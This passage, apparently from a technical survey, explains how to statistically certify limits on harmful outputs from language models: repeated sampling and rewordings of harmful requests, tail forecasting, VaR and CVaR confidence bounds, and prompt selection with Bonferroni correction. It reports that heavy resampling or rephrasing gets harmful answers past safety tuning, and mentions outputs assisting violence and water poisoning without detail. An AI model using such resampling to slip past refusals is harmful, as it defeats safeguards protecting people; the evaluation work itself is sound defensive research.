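In the repeated-sampling experiment from the first section, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-tuned open models, without using jailbreaks to disguise the requests. For each request, each model gave one greedy answer and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

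| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The table's 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer per sample has a 63% chance of being counted. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. The table's two columns also differ in decoding method and number of tries, so the table can't separate their effects.

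Judge errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that mislabels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag 63% of requests whose answers are all harmless. The figure for Olmo-3-7B is much lower with the same judge, which suggests that errors are less common than that, at least on Olmo's refusals. But some requests in the last column may be false alarms, and Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations.

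The wording of a request also affects the risk. For 309 of the requests, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings each. Many of these changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the worst rewording raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. A calibration set with one tidy version of each question can therefore misestimate the risk for users who phrase it differently, which is another reason to prefer logs of real messages.

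### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still gives only a rough estimate of how often rare harms occur. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from a related model that produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the related model. An answer that the related model gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate for the original model. In their tests, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and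 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

These estimates are useful for finding weak spots, but they don't provide an upper bound. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the related model hardly ever gives, the sample will probably miss it. The estimate will then be too low, and the operator won't be able to tell from the data. A few answers with very large weights can also dominate the average, so bounds for scores between 0 and 1 don't directly apply. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a proprietary model don't have.

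Repeated sampling can give a statistical guarantee for a single prompt. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) applies binomial confidence bounds to the outputs for a fixed prompt, without assuming anything about their distribution. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful output, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate for that prompt is at most 0.03%. The bound applies only to that prompt, no matter how many more samples the operator takes from it.

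### Forecasting from small samples

A guarantee about the whole population of prompts requires many samples when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates that a sample needs about 30,000 independent outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a harm with a rate of one in 10,000, and about 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get further by extrapolating. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the bad behaviour and convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to shares too small to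 observe.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have scores above −2.0 (a harm probability of 0.06%) and the top 0.1% have scores above −1.5 (1.1%). Each tenfold drop in the share of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the line predicts a score of −0.5 for the top 0.001%, or a harm probability of 19%. The operator would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful output about one time in five, even though hardly any of the 1,000 tested queries had a harm probability above 1%.

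Jones and colleagues tested this on generated queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific sentence, which takes much less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method did about as well or better. When the worst query's p was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

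That is impressive for such small samples, but it isn't a guarantee. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a certified bound with δ = 0.05 may be too low at most 5% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, so accuracy depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The line is fitted to ten queries, and no finite sample can show that the trend stays straight beyond them.

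The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test set may contain no examples of a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives an example in which a million test prompts would probably include none of a dangerous kind, while ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred. Missing such prompts makes the forecast underestimate the risk.

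Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst harm probability on unseen queries and report good accuracy, but their test was easier than deployment. They split their 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request appeared in both sets, and the unseen queries were mostly new wordings of requests already used in the forecast. Splitting by request would have been a better test.

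An operator can still use a forecast to decide which topics need more testing, or whether a model is worth calibrating. But the certificate should be based on independently drawn prompts, with either one output or one properly computed number for each.

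## Computing an upper bound on the harm tail

Suppose an operator has fixed one configuration and has n independent harm scores from it. For a VaR limit, the operator only has to count the scores above α. A CVaR limit takes more work, because CVaR depends on how high the worst scores are, including any that the sample missed. The calculations in this section assume a single configuration, so an operator who tests several needs a smaller δ for each, as the next section explains.

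### Counting exceedances for a VaR limit

To show that a configuration meets a VaR limit, the operator needs evidence that its exceedance rate, the fraction of scores above α, is at most 1 − β. The chatbot experiment of Zollo and colleagues used n = 3,500, β = 0.925 and α = δ = 0.05. A configuration exactly at that limit has an exceedance rate of 7.5% and would produce an average of 262.5 scores above 0.05 in a sample of 3,500.

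A count slightly below 262.5 isn't enough, because a configuration that breaks the limit could produce it by luck. The number of scores above α follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The operator therefore finds the largest whole number k for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − β) ≤ k) ≤ δ

and certifies the configuration if at most k scores are above α. With these numbers, the probability of 236 or fewer exceedances is 4.6%, and the probability of 237 or fewer is 5.3%, so k is 236, or 6.74% of the sample. A configuration with a true rate above 7.5% would pass even less often than 4.6% of the time.

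The same calculation gives the 237th highest score as an upper confidence bound on the VaR. If that score is at most 0.05, no more than 236 scores are above 0.05.

This bound is exact for any sample size and any distribution of scores. Ties and large numbers of zeros don't affect this, because each score is either above α or not.

A configuration that meets the limit can still fail the test. Such a configuration passes only about 29% of the time if its true exceedance rate is 7%, and about 97% of the time if the rate is 6%. Testing on more prompts would make these failures less frequent.

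At β = 0.999, a configuration tested on 3,500 prompts can be certified only if the sample contains no exceedances. A configuration with an exceedance rate exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 3% chance of producing none and a 14% chance of producing at most one. With fewer than 2,995 prompts, even a sample with no exceedances isn't enough to certify the configuration.

### Bounding every quantile at once

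For CVaR, Snell and colleagues use a *confidence band*, a curve that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies on or above the true quantile function Q(p) at every p. When it does, its average over p from β to 1 is at least the CVaR, so that average is an upper confidence bound on the CVaR.

The simplest band comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, named after three statisticians who published it in 1956. It limits how far the sample can be from the population at any score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of sampled scores at or below x is within ε of the true share F(x), for every x at once, where

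ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

and log is the natural logarithm. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 6,000 prompts, and with δ = 0.05 this gives ε = 0.0175. If 95% of the sampled scores are at most 0.3, the operator can conclude that at least 93.2% of the population's scores are.

To turn this into a bound on CVaR, the operator:

1. sorts the n scores from low to high;
2. bounds Q(p) by the score at rank n(p + ε), rounded up, so that the bound on the 0.90 quantile is roughly the sample's 0.9175 quantile;
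3. sets the bound to 1, the maximum possible score, wherever p is above 1 − ε, because the ranks have run out;
4. averages these bounds over p from β to 1.

At β = 0.90, the tail of a sample of 6,000 contains 600 scores. The DKW calculation sets about 105 of these to the maximum score of 1 and uses the highest observed scores for the other 495. Even if all 6,000 observed scores are zero, the CVaR bound is therefore 105/600, or about 0.175. In general, the bound is at least ε/(1 − β).

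That floor is higher than 0.15, the strictest limit that Chen and colleagues tested. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 74,000 prompts. Snell and colleagues use a slightly tighter one-sided version of the inequality, with log(1/δ) in place of log(2/δ), since an upper bound on harm is wrong only if it is too low. This lowers the floor for 6,000 prompts to 0.158.

### Why the DKW band is loose in the tail

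The DKW band allows the same error, ε, at every quantile, but sampling error is much smaller near the ends of the distribution. If scores vary continuously, the share of the sample at or below the true p-quantile has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 6,000 scores, this is 0.0065 at the median and 0.0004 at the 0.999 quantile. An ε of 0.0175 is therefore less than three standard deviations at the median but about 43 at the 0.999 quantile.

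*Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) gives an example of this weakness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which relies on the same constant-width band, is applied to 20 observations to check whether they could have come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Five of them are above one million, which is impossible under that distribution, but the test doesn't reject the uniform distribution at the 10% level. It also doesn't reject it when 500 of 200,000 observations are above one million.

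### The Berk-Jones band

The Berk-Jones band lets the allowance vary with the quantile. It is based on the share of the population at or below the i-th smallest of n scores. For any continuous distribution of scores, this share follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, which has a mean of i/(n + 1) and is much narrower when i is near 1 or n than when i is near the middle.

The operator builds the band as follows:

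1. Choose a small probability η, the same for every rank.
2. For each i, find the value b_i that a Beta(i, n − i + 1) variable falls below with probability η.
3. Adjust η until the probability that at least one of the n shares falls below its b_i is exactly δ.
4. For p between b_(i−1) and b_i, bound Q(p) by the i-th smallest score. For p above b_n, bound it by 1.
5. Average these bounds over p from β to 1.

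The third step is the difficult one. Setting η = δ would be too lenient, because the bound can fail at any of the n ranks. Setting η = δ/n would be valid but too strict, because failures at neighbouring ranks tend to occur together. *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands* (Weine, McPeek and Abney, 2021) gives an approximation that, when adapted to a one-sided band, puts η at about 0.0008 for n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, compared with about 0.000008 for δ/n.

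The Berk-Jones bound is much tighter than the DKW band at the highest observed score. The chance that all 6,000 scores come from the lowest share b of the population is b^6000. Setting this equal to 0.0008 gives b = 0.9988, so the operator can assume that at most 0.12% of the population lies above that score, compared with 1.75% under DKW. If every observed score is zero, the Berk-Jones bound on CVaR at 0.90 is 0.0012/0.1, or about 0.012, while the DKW bound is 0.175.

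| Part of the distribution, n = 6,000 | DKW allowance | Berk-Jones allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0175 | about 0.020 |
| 0.90 quantile | 0.0175 | about 0.013 |
| Above the highest score | 0.0175 | about 0.0012 |

The Berk-Jones band is slightly wider at the median, but a limit on the harm tail doesn't depend on the median.

No valid method could give an upper bound much below 0.005 for this clean sample. Suppose just under 0.05% of outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. The true CVaR is then just under 0.0005/0.1 = 0.005, and a sample of 6,000 will contain only zeros slightly more than 5% of the time. A method that reported a smaller upper bound for such samples would fail too often. The bound of 0.012 is larger than 0.005 because the band has to hold at every quantile.

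Snell and colleagues tighten the bound with a *truncated* Berk-Jones band, which drops the low ranks. Those ranks have no effect on quantiles above β, and dropping them allows a somewhat larger η for the ranks that remain. They tested the bounds on an image-recognition task with 500 calibration images, dividing δ across the 500 thresholds they chose among. The CVaR at 0.90 on test images was about 0.21.

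| Method | Upper bound on CVaR |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (constant width) | 0.971 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.453 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 |

The constant-width band was almost useless here because ε was about 0.096 after the correction for 500 thresholds. That covers nearly the whole top tenth of the distribution, so the calculation treated almost every loss in the tail as the maximum. Even the best bound was twice the actual CVaR.

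Bands are also conservative because a band fails if it falls below Q at any single quantile, even when its average over a range is still at least as high as Q's. In two further experiments with a fixed threshold, Snell and colleagues bounded the average of the quantiles between 0.6 and 0.9. The truncated bands failed at some quantile in 2.6% to 4.3% of trials, while the bounds on the average failed in at most 0.5%, although δ allowed failures in 5%.

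A full Berk-Jones band covers VaR and CVaR at every β simultaneously, so the operator can choose the risk measure after seeing the data. This is useful if a regulator later asks for a different tail level. An operator who needs only one VaR limit is better off counting exceedances, although Zollo and colleagues used a Berk-Jones band for theirs. For a single configuration with n = 3,500, the Berk-Jones band allows only about 215 exceedances, compared with 236 for the exact count and 182 for the DKW band.

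Both bands remain valid when many scores are tied. The Beta distribution is exact only for continuous scores, but the proof by Snell and colleagues also covers distributions with jumps. Compared with the Beta calculation, ties can only increase the true share of scores at or below a given value, which makes the bound more cautious.

Finding η used to be slow. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) gives a method whose running time grows with n², and Goldman and Kaplan's approximation takes a couple of seconds for 100,000 observations. Because of the computation required, Chen and colleagues repeated their Berk-Jones experiments only 3 times and those for the other methods 15 times. But η depends only on n and δ, so an operator can compute it once and reuse it for every configuration with the same sample size.

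### The L-statistic bound

Chen and colleagues get a tighter bound by estimating only the risk measure they need and adding a margin for sampling error. Their estimate is an *L-statistic*, a weighted sum of sorted scores. For CVaR at 0.90 with 6,000 scores, each of the 600 highest scores has weight 1/600 and the rest have weight zero, so the estimate is the average of the top 600.

The margin comes from the normal distribution. The operator replaces every score below the sample VaR with the VaR, computes the variance V of the resulting list, and calculates

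upper bound = sample CVaR + z × √V / ((1 − β) × √n)

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05. Replacing the low scores makes sense because differences among them don't affect the tail average.

Suppose 60 of the 6,000 scores are 1 and the rest are 0. The sample CVaR is 60/600 = 0.10, and the sample VaR is 0, so the replacement changes nothing. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the margin is 1.645 × 0.0995/(0.1 × 77.5) ≈ 0.021. The upper bound is 0.121, compared with about 0.147 for Berk-Jones and 0.275 for DKW. A later section describes how Chen and colleagues compared the three bounds on a language model's outputs.

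They describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but their theorem holds only in the limit of large n and gives no sample size at which the approximation is close enough. For example, if all the scores are zero, the variance and the margin are also zero, so the method reports a CVaR bound of exactly 0, even for a sample of 20.

The L-statistic bound can also fail too often when the sample contains a few severe scores. Suppose every output scores 0 or 1, and slightly more than one in 1,000 scores 1. The CVaR at 0.90 is then slightly above 0.01, so an operator with a limit of 0.01 should reject the configuration. With 6,000 prompts, the L-statistic bound is below 0.01 whenever the sample contains three or fewer scores of 1, which happens about 15% of the time, three times the stated failure probability. An operator could never use the Berk-Jones bound to certify a configuration at this limit,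 because that bound can't fall below 0.012.

With a limit of 0.20, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 6%, because the sample contains about 120 severe scores and the normal approximation works well. Chen and colleagues' experiments used limits of 0.15 to 0.35, a range where the approximation also works well. For strict limits on rare harms, 6,000 prompts may be far too few for the approximation to be accurate.

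### Whether zero scores break the L-statistic bound

The theorem also assumes that scores have a continuous distribution, so no single value has a positive probability. Abstentions, which all score zero, violate this assumption, and so does a judge that scores in steps of 0.25.

The spike at zero causes few problems for CVaR. If 70% of outputs score zero and β is 0.90, the spike lies well below the VaR. The variance formula doesn't use the values of scores below the VaR, so only their number affects the margin. If more than 90% of outputs score zero, the VaR is zero, so the CVaR is the mean score divided by 0.1, and the normal approximation for a mean doesn't require continuous scores.

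The sampling error of the CVaR no longer follows a normal distribution when there is a gap in the scores at the VaR. For example, if almost exactly 90% of outputs score zero and the lowest possible score above that is 0.25, the sample VaR will be 0 in some samples and 0.25 in others. An operator can check for this by looking for a sharp jump in the sorted scores near rank nβ.

Abstentions score zero, so a stricter filter leaves fewer nonzero scores for estimating the tail. The normal approximation therefore tends to be worst for the strictest filters. If only a few severe scores remain, the operator should use the Berk-Jones bound or collect more data.

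The continuity assumption is a bigger problem for VaR because the margin depends on the density of scores at the quantile, and that density is undefined if many scores are tied there. Chen and colleagues estimate the margin by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly resampling the observed scores and measuring how much the quantile varies. The binomial count is exact and needs no such estimate, so there is little reason to use an approximation for a single VaR limit.

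### Bayesian quadrature

A newer approach tries to avoid the drawbacks of a full band without relying on a normal approximation. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) developed it for the average loss, and *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (CVPR 2026) extended it to CVaR. The method draws n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and uses them as guesses for the unknown population shares at or below each observed score. Each set of guesses gives one possible value for the CVaR bound, with the share above the highest guess assigned the maximum score. The main experiments repeat this 5,000 times and accept a configuration if at least 95% of such values can be shown to be at or below α.

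For 6,000 scores of zero, the 95th percentile of these values is about 0.005, the lowest that any valid method could give. But the theorem in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* treats the calibration sample as fixed, so its probability covers only the computer's random draws. The usual guarantee has to allow for an unlucky calibration sample, so the theorem doesn't establish it. The proof also assumes that the random guesses match the true population shares, but the implementation draws them independently of the data. Until someone proves the usual guarantee for CVaR, an operator should treat these bounds as good approximations.

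The table compares the methods at δ = 0.05. The VaR column uses the chatbot example with 3,500 prompts, and the CVaR columns use 6,000 prompts at β = 0.90.

| Method | Assumptions beyond independent draws | VaR: exceedances allowed | CVaR bound, all scores 0 | CVaR bound, 60 scores of 1 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial count | None | 236 | VaR only | VaR only | Immediate |
| DKW band (two-sided) | Known maximum score | 182 | 0.175 | 0.275 | Immediate |
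| Berk-Jones band | Known maximum score | about 215 | 0.012 | 0.147 | One search for η per n and δ |
| L-statistic | Many severe scores in the sample; continuous scores in the proof | Varies with the scores | 0 (not valid) | 0.121 | Immediate for CVaR, resampling for VaR |
| Bayesian quadrature | Known maximum score; usual guarantee unproven for CVaR | Not applicable | 0.005 | 0.124 | Thousands of random draws |

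## Choosing the most helpful prompt from a fixed list that meets the limit

An operator rarely has only one system prompt to consider. Prompt Risk Control, the procedure that Zollo and colleagues proposed, bounds the risk of every prompt on a list and then picks a helpful one from those that meet the limit. The operator:

1. writes the list of candidate prompts and fixes α, β and δ;
2. runs every candidate on the same n calibration queries;
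3. scores each output for harm and, separately, for helpfulness;
4. computes an upper confidence bound on the risk of each candidate;
5. keeps the candidates whose bound is at or below α;
6. deploys the survivor with the highest average helpfulness.

A candidate prompt can include sample exchanges as well as an instruction. Zollo and colleagues imagine a company with five instructions and five sample exchanges to show the model, which combine into 25 candidates. The operator has to complete the list before looking at any calibration scores. (The next section covers prompts written during the search.) Generating the outputs is usually the main expense, since running 20 prompts on 3,500 queries produces 70,000 outputs.

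Every surviving prompt already meets the limit, so the operator does not need to deploy the one with the lowest bound in the last step. That prompt may well be the one that makes the model refuse most often.

The procedure is meant to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that *every* surviving prompt has a true risk of at most α. This is stronger than the claim in the last section, which was about a single prompt.

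### Why a longer list needs a stricter test

With 3,500 queries and the company's limit (VaR at 0.925 of at most 0.05), a single prompt passes if at most 236 outputs score above 0.05. A prompt whose true exceedance rate is just over 7.5% passes this test by luck about 4.6% of the time.

Suppose the list has 20 prompts, all just over the limit. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.954^20, or 61%. The prompts share the same queries, so their results tend to rise and fall together and the actual chance is probably lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

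A prompt that leads the model to comply with more requests may score higher on both helpfulness and harm. Among the prompts that pass, the most helpful one is then more likely than the others to have passed by luck.

The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of N prompts with a failure probability of δ/N instead of δ. Each prompt that breaks the limit then passes with probability at most δ/N. The chance that at least one of them passes is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ because there are at most N such prompts. This holds even if the prompts' results depend on one another, so the operator can test all the prompts on the same queries.

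For 20 prompts and δ = 0.05, each test has a failure probability of 0.25%. A prompt exactly at the limit produces 219 or fewer exceedances 0.24% of the time and 220 or fewer 0.29% of the time. The maximum allowed number of exceedances therefore drops from 236 (6.74% of the sample) to 219 (6.26%).

| Prompts on the list | Chance of a false pass without the correction | Exceedances allowed with the correction | Chance that a prompt with a true rate of 6% passes with the correction |
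|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 236 | 97% |
| 5 | 21% | 226 | 88% |
| 20 | 61% | 219 | 75% |
| 100 | 99% | 212 | 57% |

The second column assumes that every prompt is just over the limit and that their results are independent.

The allowance falls slowly as the list grows, and the drop mostly affects prompts close to the limit. A prompt with a true rate of 5% still passes almost every time on a list of 100. With 20 prompts, the operator would need about 9,500 queries to bring the allowance back to 6.74%.

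These figures are for the exact binomial count. Zollo and colleagues used a Berk-Jones band, which allows about 215 exceedances for one prompt and about 200 for each of 20 prompts.

N has to include every prompt the operator tested on the calibration queries, even those later discarded. An operator who tests 50 prompts and drops the 30 with the worst harm scores still has to divide δ by 50, not 20. Prompts dropped using only a separate set of queries don't count toward N.

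Adding a second harm scorer also adds tests, because Zollo and colleagues count each pairing of a prompt with a scorer as one test. With 20 prompts and two scorers, each test must use δ/40. Several tail measures for the same scorer need no further correction if they are all computed from the same confidence band.

### Ranking the survivors on the same queries

The operator can reuse the calibration queries to compare the helpfulness of the prompts that passed without invalidating the guarantee, because the guarantee covers all of those prompts at once. If every prompt that passed meets the limit, then so does whichever one the operator picks, whether the choice is based on helpfulness, cost or personal taste. In an example from King's College London (2025), the aim was to find the shortest prompt among those that had passed.

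Suppose these four imaginary prompts are the most helpful on a list of 20, each tested on 3,500 queries:

| Prompt | Average helpfulness | Outputs above 0.05 | Passes at 236 (no correction) | Passes at 219 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 310 | No | No |
| B | 0.66 | 228 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.63 | 214 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.58 | 180 | Yes | Yes |

The correction changes the operator's choice from prompt B to prompt C, which scores 0.03 lower on helpfulness. Prompt B may well meet the limit, but the data are too weak to show that for a list this long.

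The guarantee doesn't cover the helpfulness score. The chosen prompt's score usually overstates its helpfulness a little, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To get an unbiased estimate, the operator should score the prompt on new queries.

It is possible to limit how much helpfulness the operator loses by picking the wrong survivor. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, prove a bound for helpfulness scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen prompt's true average is below that of the best survivor by at most

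√(2 × log(2N/δ) / n)

For 20 prompts, 3,500 queries and δ = 0.05, this is 0.062. In the example above, prompt D could therefore actually be more helpful than prompt C, even though it scored 0.05 lower. This δ adds to the one for harm, so both statements hold together with probability at least 90%. Jawad and colleagues used separate examples for harm and helpfulness, but the formula also works when both scores come from the same queries, because it covers all N prompts at once.

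### The chatbot experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the procedure on Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11.3 billion parameters. They ran 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and applied the limit from the company example. Detoxify scores several kinds of toxicity separately, such as threats and insults, and they used the highest score as the harm score. They scored helpfulness with a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers.

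The prompt with the highest average reward exceeded the limit on separate test queries. The procedure instead selected the prompt with the highest reward among those it had not ruled out, and that prompt met the limit on the same queries.

The two prompts were very similar, and both began by calling the model a helpful chatbot. The one with the best reward then asked it to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", while the selected one mentioned "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". It would have been hard to guess from the wording which was safer, which is a good reason to measure each prompt's risk.

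Zollo and colleagues list 50 such prompts in an appendix, and none includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests. So the experiment doesn't show how much helpfulness an operator would lose by adding one, though that is probably the first thing most operators would try.

The selected prompt had a lower average reward, but the paper shows the rewards only in a chart and gives no figure for the difference. A separate experiment on summarising patients' questions, which limited how uneven quality could be across summaries, also showed a clear trade-off between meeting the limit and average quality.

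They also print the test output at the 0.925 quantile for each prompt. For the prompt with the best reward, that output suggested a method in response to a request for help with a mass killing. For the selected prompt, it was a harmless answer to a question about music bars, and the model refused the violent request under this prompt.

This striking contrast is between only two outputs. Each is the one that fell at that rank, and the outputs ranked just above and below it could be quite different. About 7.5% of the selected prompt's outputs scored at least as high as the harmless answer, and the paper doesn't show them.

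### Whether the experiment corrected for 20 prompts

The paper gives δ = 0.05 for the chatbot experiment but doesn't say whether the researchers divided it by 20. They define the guarantee as covering every surviving prompt, which would normally require a correction. They recommend Bonferroni for operators who limit several kinds of harm. In an appendix on shifts in the mix of user queries, they analyze one fixed system prompt and recommend a union bound, the argument behind Bonferroni, for a set of them.

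Without a correction for testing several prompts, the chance of a false pass could have been well above 5%. We can't tell from the test result whether a correction was made, because a prompt selected without one will often meet the limit anyway.

It is also unclear how Zollo and colleagues narrowed 50 prompts to 20. The two prompts they quote are 23rd and 32nd on the list, so they didn't just take the first 20. The instructions published with their code describe generating a moderate number of outputs first, with a sample command for 50 prompts, and then a larger number for "chosen" prompts. The right divisor is 50 if they chose the prompts by harm scores and then reused the same queries for calibration, but 20 if they chose at random or on other queries.

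An operator can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the full list of prompts tested, how they narrowed the list, and the value of δ used for each test.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The paper reports one calibration sample for the chatbot, which illustrates the procedure but can't show how often the procedure fails. Checking a 5% failure rate would require repeating the procedure with many different samples.

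The model also used greedy decoding, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that samples its words at random.

Calibration and testing both used Detoxify's scores as the ground truth, so the test could not reveal the polite but harmful answers that Detoxify is likely to miss. The paper contains a probable example, in which the model is asked about poisoning a water supply, offers to help and asks for more details.

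Two prompts that meet the VaR limit could also differ greatly in how harmful their worst 7.5% of outputs are, because the limit does not constrain this. The procedure would still pick the prompt with the higher reward. An operator who already has a Berk-Jones band for each prompt can compute a CVaR bound from it, and either add a CVaR limit or use the bound to choose between passing prompts with similar helpfulness.

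### When no prompt passes

An empty result can mean that every prompt breaks the limit, or that there isn't enough data to show that any prompt meets it. The exceedance counts help distinguish these cases. With an allowance of 219, a best prompt with 225 exceedances (6.4%) may well meet the limit, and a larger sample would have a good chance of certifying it. If the best prompt has 300 (8.6%), more data will probably confirm that it is over the limit.

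Testing again on new queries gives every bad prompt a second chance to pass by luck. An operator who expects to need a second round can plan for it by using half of δ in each round. With 20 prompts and δ = 0.05, each test then has a failure probability of 0.00125. An operator who repeats the full test at δ = 0.05 until something passes has no guarantee.

The operator could also raise α. Normally α has to be fixed in advance, but raising it later is statistically sound if the bounds include the correction, because the corrected bounds hold for all the prompts at once, whatever the limit was. If the lowest bound on VaR is 0.08, the operator can claim that the prompt with that bound has a VaR of at most 0.08. With a full Berk-Jones band, the operator can change β as well. But if outputs scoring above 0.05 could hurt somebody, a valid bound of 0.08 is only evidence that the chatbot isn't ready.

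Otherwise, the operator has to change the system by writing better prompts, adding an output filter or switching to another model. An operator with access to the model's parameters can also retrain it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model with separate measures of helpfulness and harm and aims for a probabilistic guarantee on harmlessness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose risk aversion the operator can adjust while it is running. The operator then has to calibrate the new system, using fresh queries if the failed results guided the changes.

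The choice of scorer can contribute to uninformative bounds. Zollo and colleagues tried to bound the quality of news summaries from Llama 2 7B, scoring each by its word overlap with a reference summary. The overlap was only 0.15 to 0.20, so the losses were 0.80 to 0.85, and the bounds on the tail were too close to 1 to be informative. They conclude that a model may need to improve before the procedure can help. A better scorer might also have helped, because a good summary can use different words from the reference. They acknowledge that such scores don't capture quality well.

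### Results with newer models

In the closest later test, Jawad and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. The model is given a system prompt to act as a guard, which reads a text and either blocks or allows it. The risk is the share of attacks that the guard misses, and usefulness is the share of harmless texts that it allows. Each attack is either missed or caught, so the calculation is the same binomial count as for a VaR limit.

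They had an automated tool write 20 prompts from training data and tested each on separate data with a Bonferroni correction and δ = 0.10. Of the prompts that passed, they chose the one that let through the largest number of harmless texts. They tried two models, two datasets of prompt injections (texts with hidden or hostile instructions to the model) and miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. At least one prompt passed in eight of the twelve combinations, and the chosen prompt's miss rate on test data was always below the limit. For GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA, the larger dataset, the prompts chosen for the three limits missed 6%, 12% and 25% of attacks, while the original prompt missed 60%.

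No prompt passed in the other four combinations, and sample size explains some of these failures better than others. The smaller dataset, Deepset, had 149 attacks for certification. At a limit of 10%, a prompt tested alone could miss nine of them and still pass, but the correction for testing 20 prompts reduced that to five, or 3.4%. Neither model had a prompt that missed so few. BIPIA had 903 attacks, and at a limit of 20% the corrected test allowed 149 misses, or 16.5%. GPT-5.4-mini still had no prompt that passed, so the prompts were probably the main problem there. A second method in the same paper, which writes new prompts during the search, certified a prompt in all twelve combinations.

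These results support the selection procedure on recent models, but they concern a guard's average error rate, not the harm in a chatbot's worst answers. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the toxicity experiment on a recent chatbot. Because such a chatbot is trained to refuse harmful requests, it might meet the old limit with every prompt on the list. The procedure would then pick the most helpful prompt.

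A useful test would need a stricter limit and therefore more data. At β = 0.999 and δ = 0.05, an operator with 20 prompts needs at least 5,989 queries before even a prompt with no exceedances can pass, about twice as many as for a single prompt, so no prompt could pass with the original experiment's 3,500 queries.

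## Searching large or growing sets of prompts and decoding settings

The operator in the last section chose among 20 system prompts and kept the decoding settings constant, but those settings also affect how harmful the outputs are. Besides temperature, most models have a top-p setting, which limits each word choice to the smallest set of the most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Combining 20 prompts with ten temperatures and five values of top-p gives 1,000 configurations.

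With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 1,000 tests has a failure probability of δ/1,000, or 0.005%. The company's limit allows at most 7.5% of outputs to exceed 0.05. With 3,500 queries, a configuration then passes only if at most 203 outputs in the sample, or 5.80%, exceed 0.05. With 20 configurations, the maximum was 219, or 6.26%.

A list 50 times as long therefore lowers the allowance by only 16 outputs. A slightly lower allowance makes a false pass many times rarer because a configuration at the limit is very unlikely to produce such low counts. A configuration with a true rate of 6% passes 75% of the time on the short list and 32% on the long one. One with a true rate of 5% still passes about 98% of the time on the long list.

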